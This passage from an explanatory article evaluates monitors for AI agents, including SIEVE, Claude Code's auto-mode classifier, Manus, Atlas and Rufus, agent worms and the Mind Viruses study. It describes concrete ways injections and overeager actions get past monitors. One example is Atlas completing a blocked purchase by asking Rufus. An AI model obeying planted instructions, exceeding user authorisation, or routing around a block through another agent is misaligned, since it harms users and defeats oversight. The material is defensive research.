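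Liang and colleagues inspected all 19 attacks that had beaten the standard version and found that in each one, the user had asked the agent to carry out a task described in an outside source, and the attacker had replaced that description. In one case, the user told the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had changed the item to sharing a budget file with an outsider, and the monitor approved the action.

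The agent and the monitor made the same mistake because neither had the original event. SIEVE normally uses the same model for both, which may cause other shared errors, but a different model would have had no better evidence here. Even the user might not have known which version was real. The monitor would need an authenticated copy of the event or some other independent record to catch this attack.

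SIEVE's option to ask the user also needs more testing. In the benchmark, a language model played the user and saw only the original request. A real user might know more, or might click "approve" without reading.

### The action classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes, and users accepted 93% of them. Its auto mode replaces most of these approvals with a monitor. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. File reads and edits inside the project don't need its approval.

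Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its monitor because they may contain injections. It also withholds the agent's messages, so that the agent can't persuade the monitor with a claim such as "the user already approved this". If a planted instruction makes the agent try to send stored passwords to an outside website, the monitor can block the attempt without having read the instruction, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent. But if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user didn't name, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the job number in a search or invented it.

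Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With tool calls alone, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. At least for this task, the monitor needed the user's request, but more context didn't always help.

The monitor works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about anything the check flags.

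| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Because these cases came from an agent that was trying to help and did too much, they don't show how often the monitor would miss an action caused by an injection.

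In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This mistake can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could benefit from it if the user's request is vague.

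A false alarm does less damage in Claude Code than in systems that stop the whole task, because the agent is told why the action was blocked and can try a safer method. If 100 harmless actions reach the monitor and its errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that it blocks at least one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared the monitor with people. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, but the gap is very large.

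In the same experiment, the monitor missed 116 commands, and the testers blocked only six of those, or 5%. If the testers had been as likely to catch these as any other command, they would have blocked about 16. The same features probably made these commands look acceptable to both the monitor and people. Asking people to approve everything the monitor had passed would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

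Anthropic also commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, trying each one ten times. No attempt succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced the full set. With so few successes to prevent, the test provides almost no evidence about how well the monitor works.

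The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of how much a monitor can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. If the review step caused the whole difference, it missed about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is the conditional miss rate from the worked example, and it can be measured here because the agent itself was easier to mislead. The figures aren't good evidence of which company's product is safer now, because Anthropic paid for the comparison and OpenAI had already released a newer version of Auto-review by the time it was published.

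In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement also held on attacks Anthropic had never seen, although the monitor began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, BestHub's second-hand summary of an outside stress test, reports much worse results. Auto mode missed 81.0% of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of 111 that didn't. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and placed permitted targets next to forbidden ones, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Some of the missed actions never reached the monitor, but it still missed 70.3% of the actions exceeding permission that did reach it. A monitor can evidently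 handle clear violations well and still be unreliable when the user's permission is unclear.

### Warnings that come after the action

Salt Labs, a security research team, tested the link between Gmail and Manus, an AI agent that can work with a user's email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognised a plain hidden instruction as malicious and interrupted the action. In a later attempt, the researchers disguised the email's content, and Manus ran their code on its server before warning the owner.

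In the second case, Manus detected the attack, so a test that counted alarms would record a success, but the warning did not stop the attack. It could still help the owner limit further damage, for instance by disconnecting the mailbox. However, if the code had sent out the owner's emails, the warning could not have helped recover them. The researchers' code was harmless, and Manus has since fixed the flaw.

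Some actions can safely run before a check. If a monitor flags an agent's change to a draft document a minute later, the software can restore the old version. Sending an email, paying a bill or running a stranger's code should wait for the monitor's approval, even if this slows the agent down. In one example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, AlignmentCheck took between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds per action, a small delay for a payment but a noticeable one for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

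### Instructions that spread between agents

When one agent's output becomes another's input, a monitor that watches only the second agent may mistake the first agent's request for the user's. Claude Code has this problem when its main agent hands part of a job to a helper, because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user asked for. Another check reviews the helper's actions when the helper returns its results, but it only adds a warning, and any harmful action has already happened by then.

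A safeguard on one company's agent also doesn't restrict another company's agent. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes an experiment in which Zenity's researchers tried to make OpenAI's Atlas browser agent buy a tablet on Amazon. OpenAI's safety measures stopped the purchase. Atlas then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete it, and Rufus did. Rufus received what looked like a normal request from a customer's account, so it didn't need to be misled.

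A planted instruction can also tell an agent to pass it on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to Morris II, an experiment with email assistants, and Prompt Infection, in which models passed instructions directly to each other. The paper also reports a newer version that spreads between different agent frameworks through the files they save.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested such an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. In 2,250 trials with five models on isolated networks, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. It spread through up to five further agents, although the text tended to degrade as models reworded it. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. But Zhang and colleagues found that the controls that would stop the attack from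 spreading were not switched on in any of the public installations they examined. Their results show that many agents are exposed, but do not show that such an attack is spreading among them.

Ideas can spread between agents without a software flaw or a hidden command. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or the dominance of AI over people. This agent could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end.

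Harmless causes spread more easily than harmful ones. AI dominance spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Spread was also much weaker when the first agent could reach the others only through a go-between. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, which fits these results. An attacker who knew about the warning might find text that overcomes it, as adaptive attackers have with other defences.

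Whether an instruction keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each affected agent converts. If each one contacts $c$ others, a share $p$ of them would adopt the instruction, and a monitor misses a share $m$ of these cases, the average number of new conversions is

$$r = c \times p \times m.$$

Suppose each agent contacts five others and 40% of them would adopt the instruction. Without a monitor, $m$ is 1 and $r$ is 2, so each affected agent converts two others on average and the instruction spreads. A monitor that randomly stops 60% of conversions lowers $r$ to 0.8, and the spread ends after about five agents on average, including the first. A monitor could therefore contain an outbreak even if it misses many conversions.

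A monitor will often give the same verdict each time it reads the same text, so its errors are unlikely to be random. If it always catches 60% of attack texts and always misses the rest, each text it misses spreads as if there were no monitor. A test averaged over many texts would still show a 60% catch rate.

False information can spread even when every agent behaves correctly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading systems built on language models. Fourteen read news, and ten pass free text between agents in different roles. If one agent summarises a false news story, the next may trade on it without following a planted instruction. The paper compares this to lawyers who cite an invented case in good faith. A monitor that checks each agent for hijacking would miss this, so the trading system has to confirm the story with a second source before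 it trades.

### When a monitor adds protection

A monitor can prevent only harm that the agent wouldn't have avoided on its own. If an agent already resists nearly every attack in a test, that test can't show that a monitor is worth adding, though one might still be worth adding to catch mistakes the agent makes when no one is attacking it. For a weaker agent, the operator should collect attacks that have worked on it and count how many the monitor stops before the agent acts. Repeating the test with revised attacks would show whether the monitor still works against an attacker who adapts.

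The monitor also needs evidence that the attacker can't change. The user's request may be enough to catch a command that has nothing to do with the user's task. Detecting a forged invoice requires the supplier database, and detecting a replaced calendar event requires the original from its organiser. Without such evidence, using a different model for the monitor may remove some mistakes it would share with the agent, but it won't reveal which document is genuine.

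The check has to cover every way of taking the action. For instance, a spending limit on the Amazon account would apply whether Atlas or Rufus made the purchase. False alarms must also be rare enough, or easy enough to recover from, that users don't switch the monitor off.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But in its own experiment, testers who had already answered 50 or more approval requests blocked only about 5% of the dangerous commands. A monitor can make human review more useful by handling routine requests, so that people see only a few serious ones a week and have time to check each against the original records.
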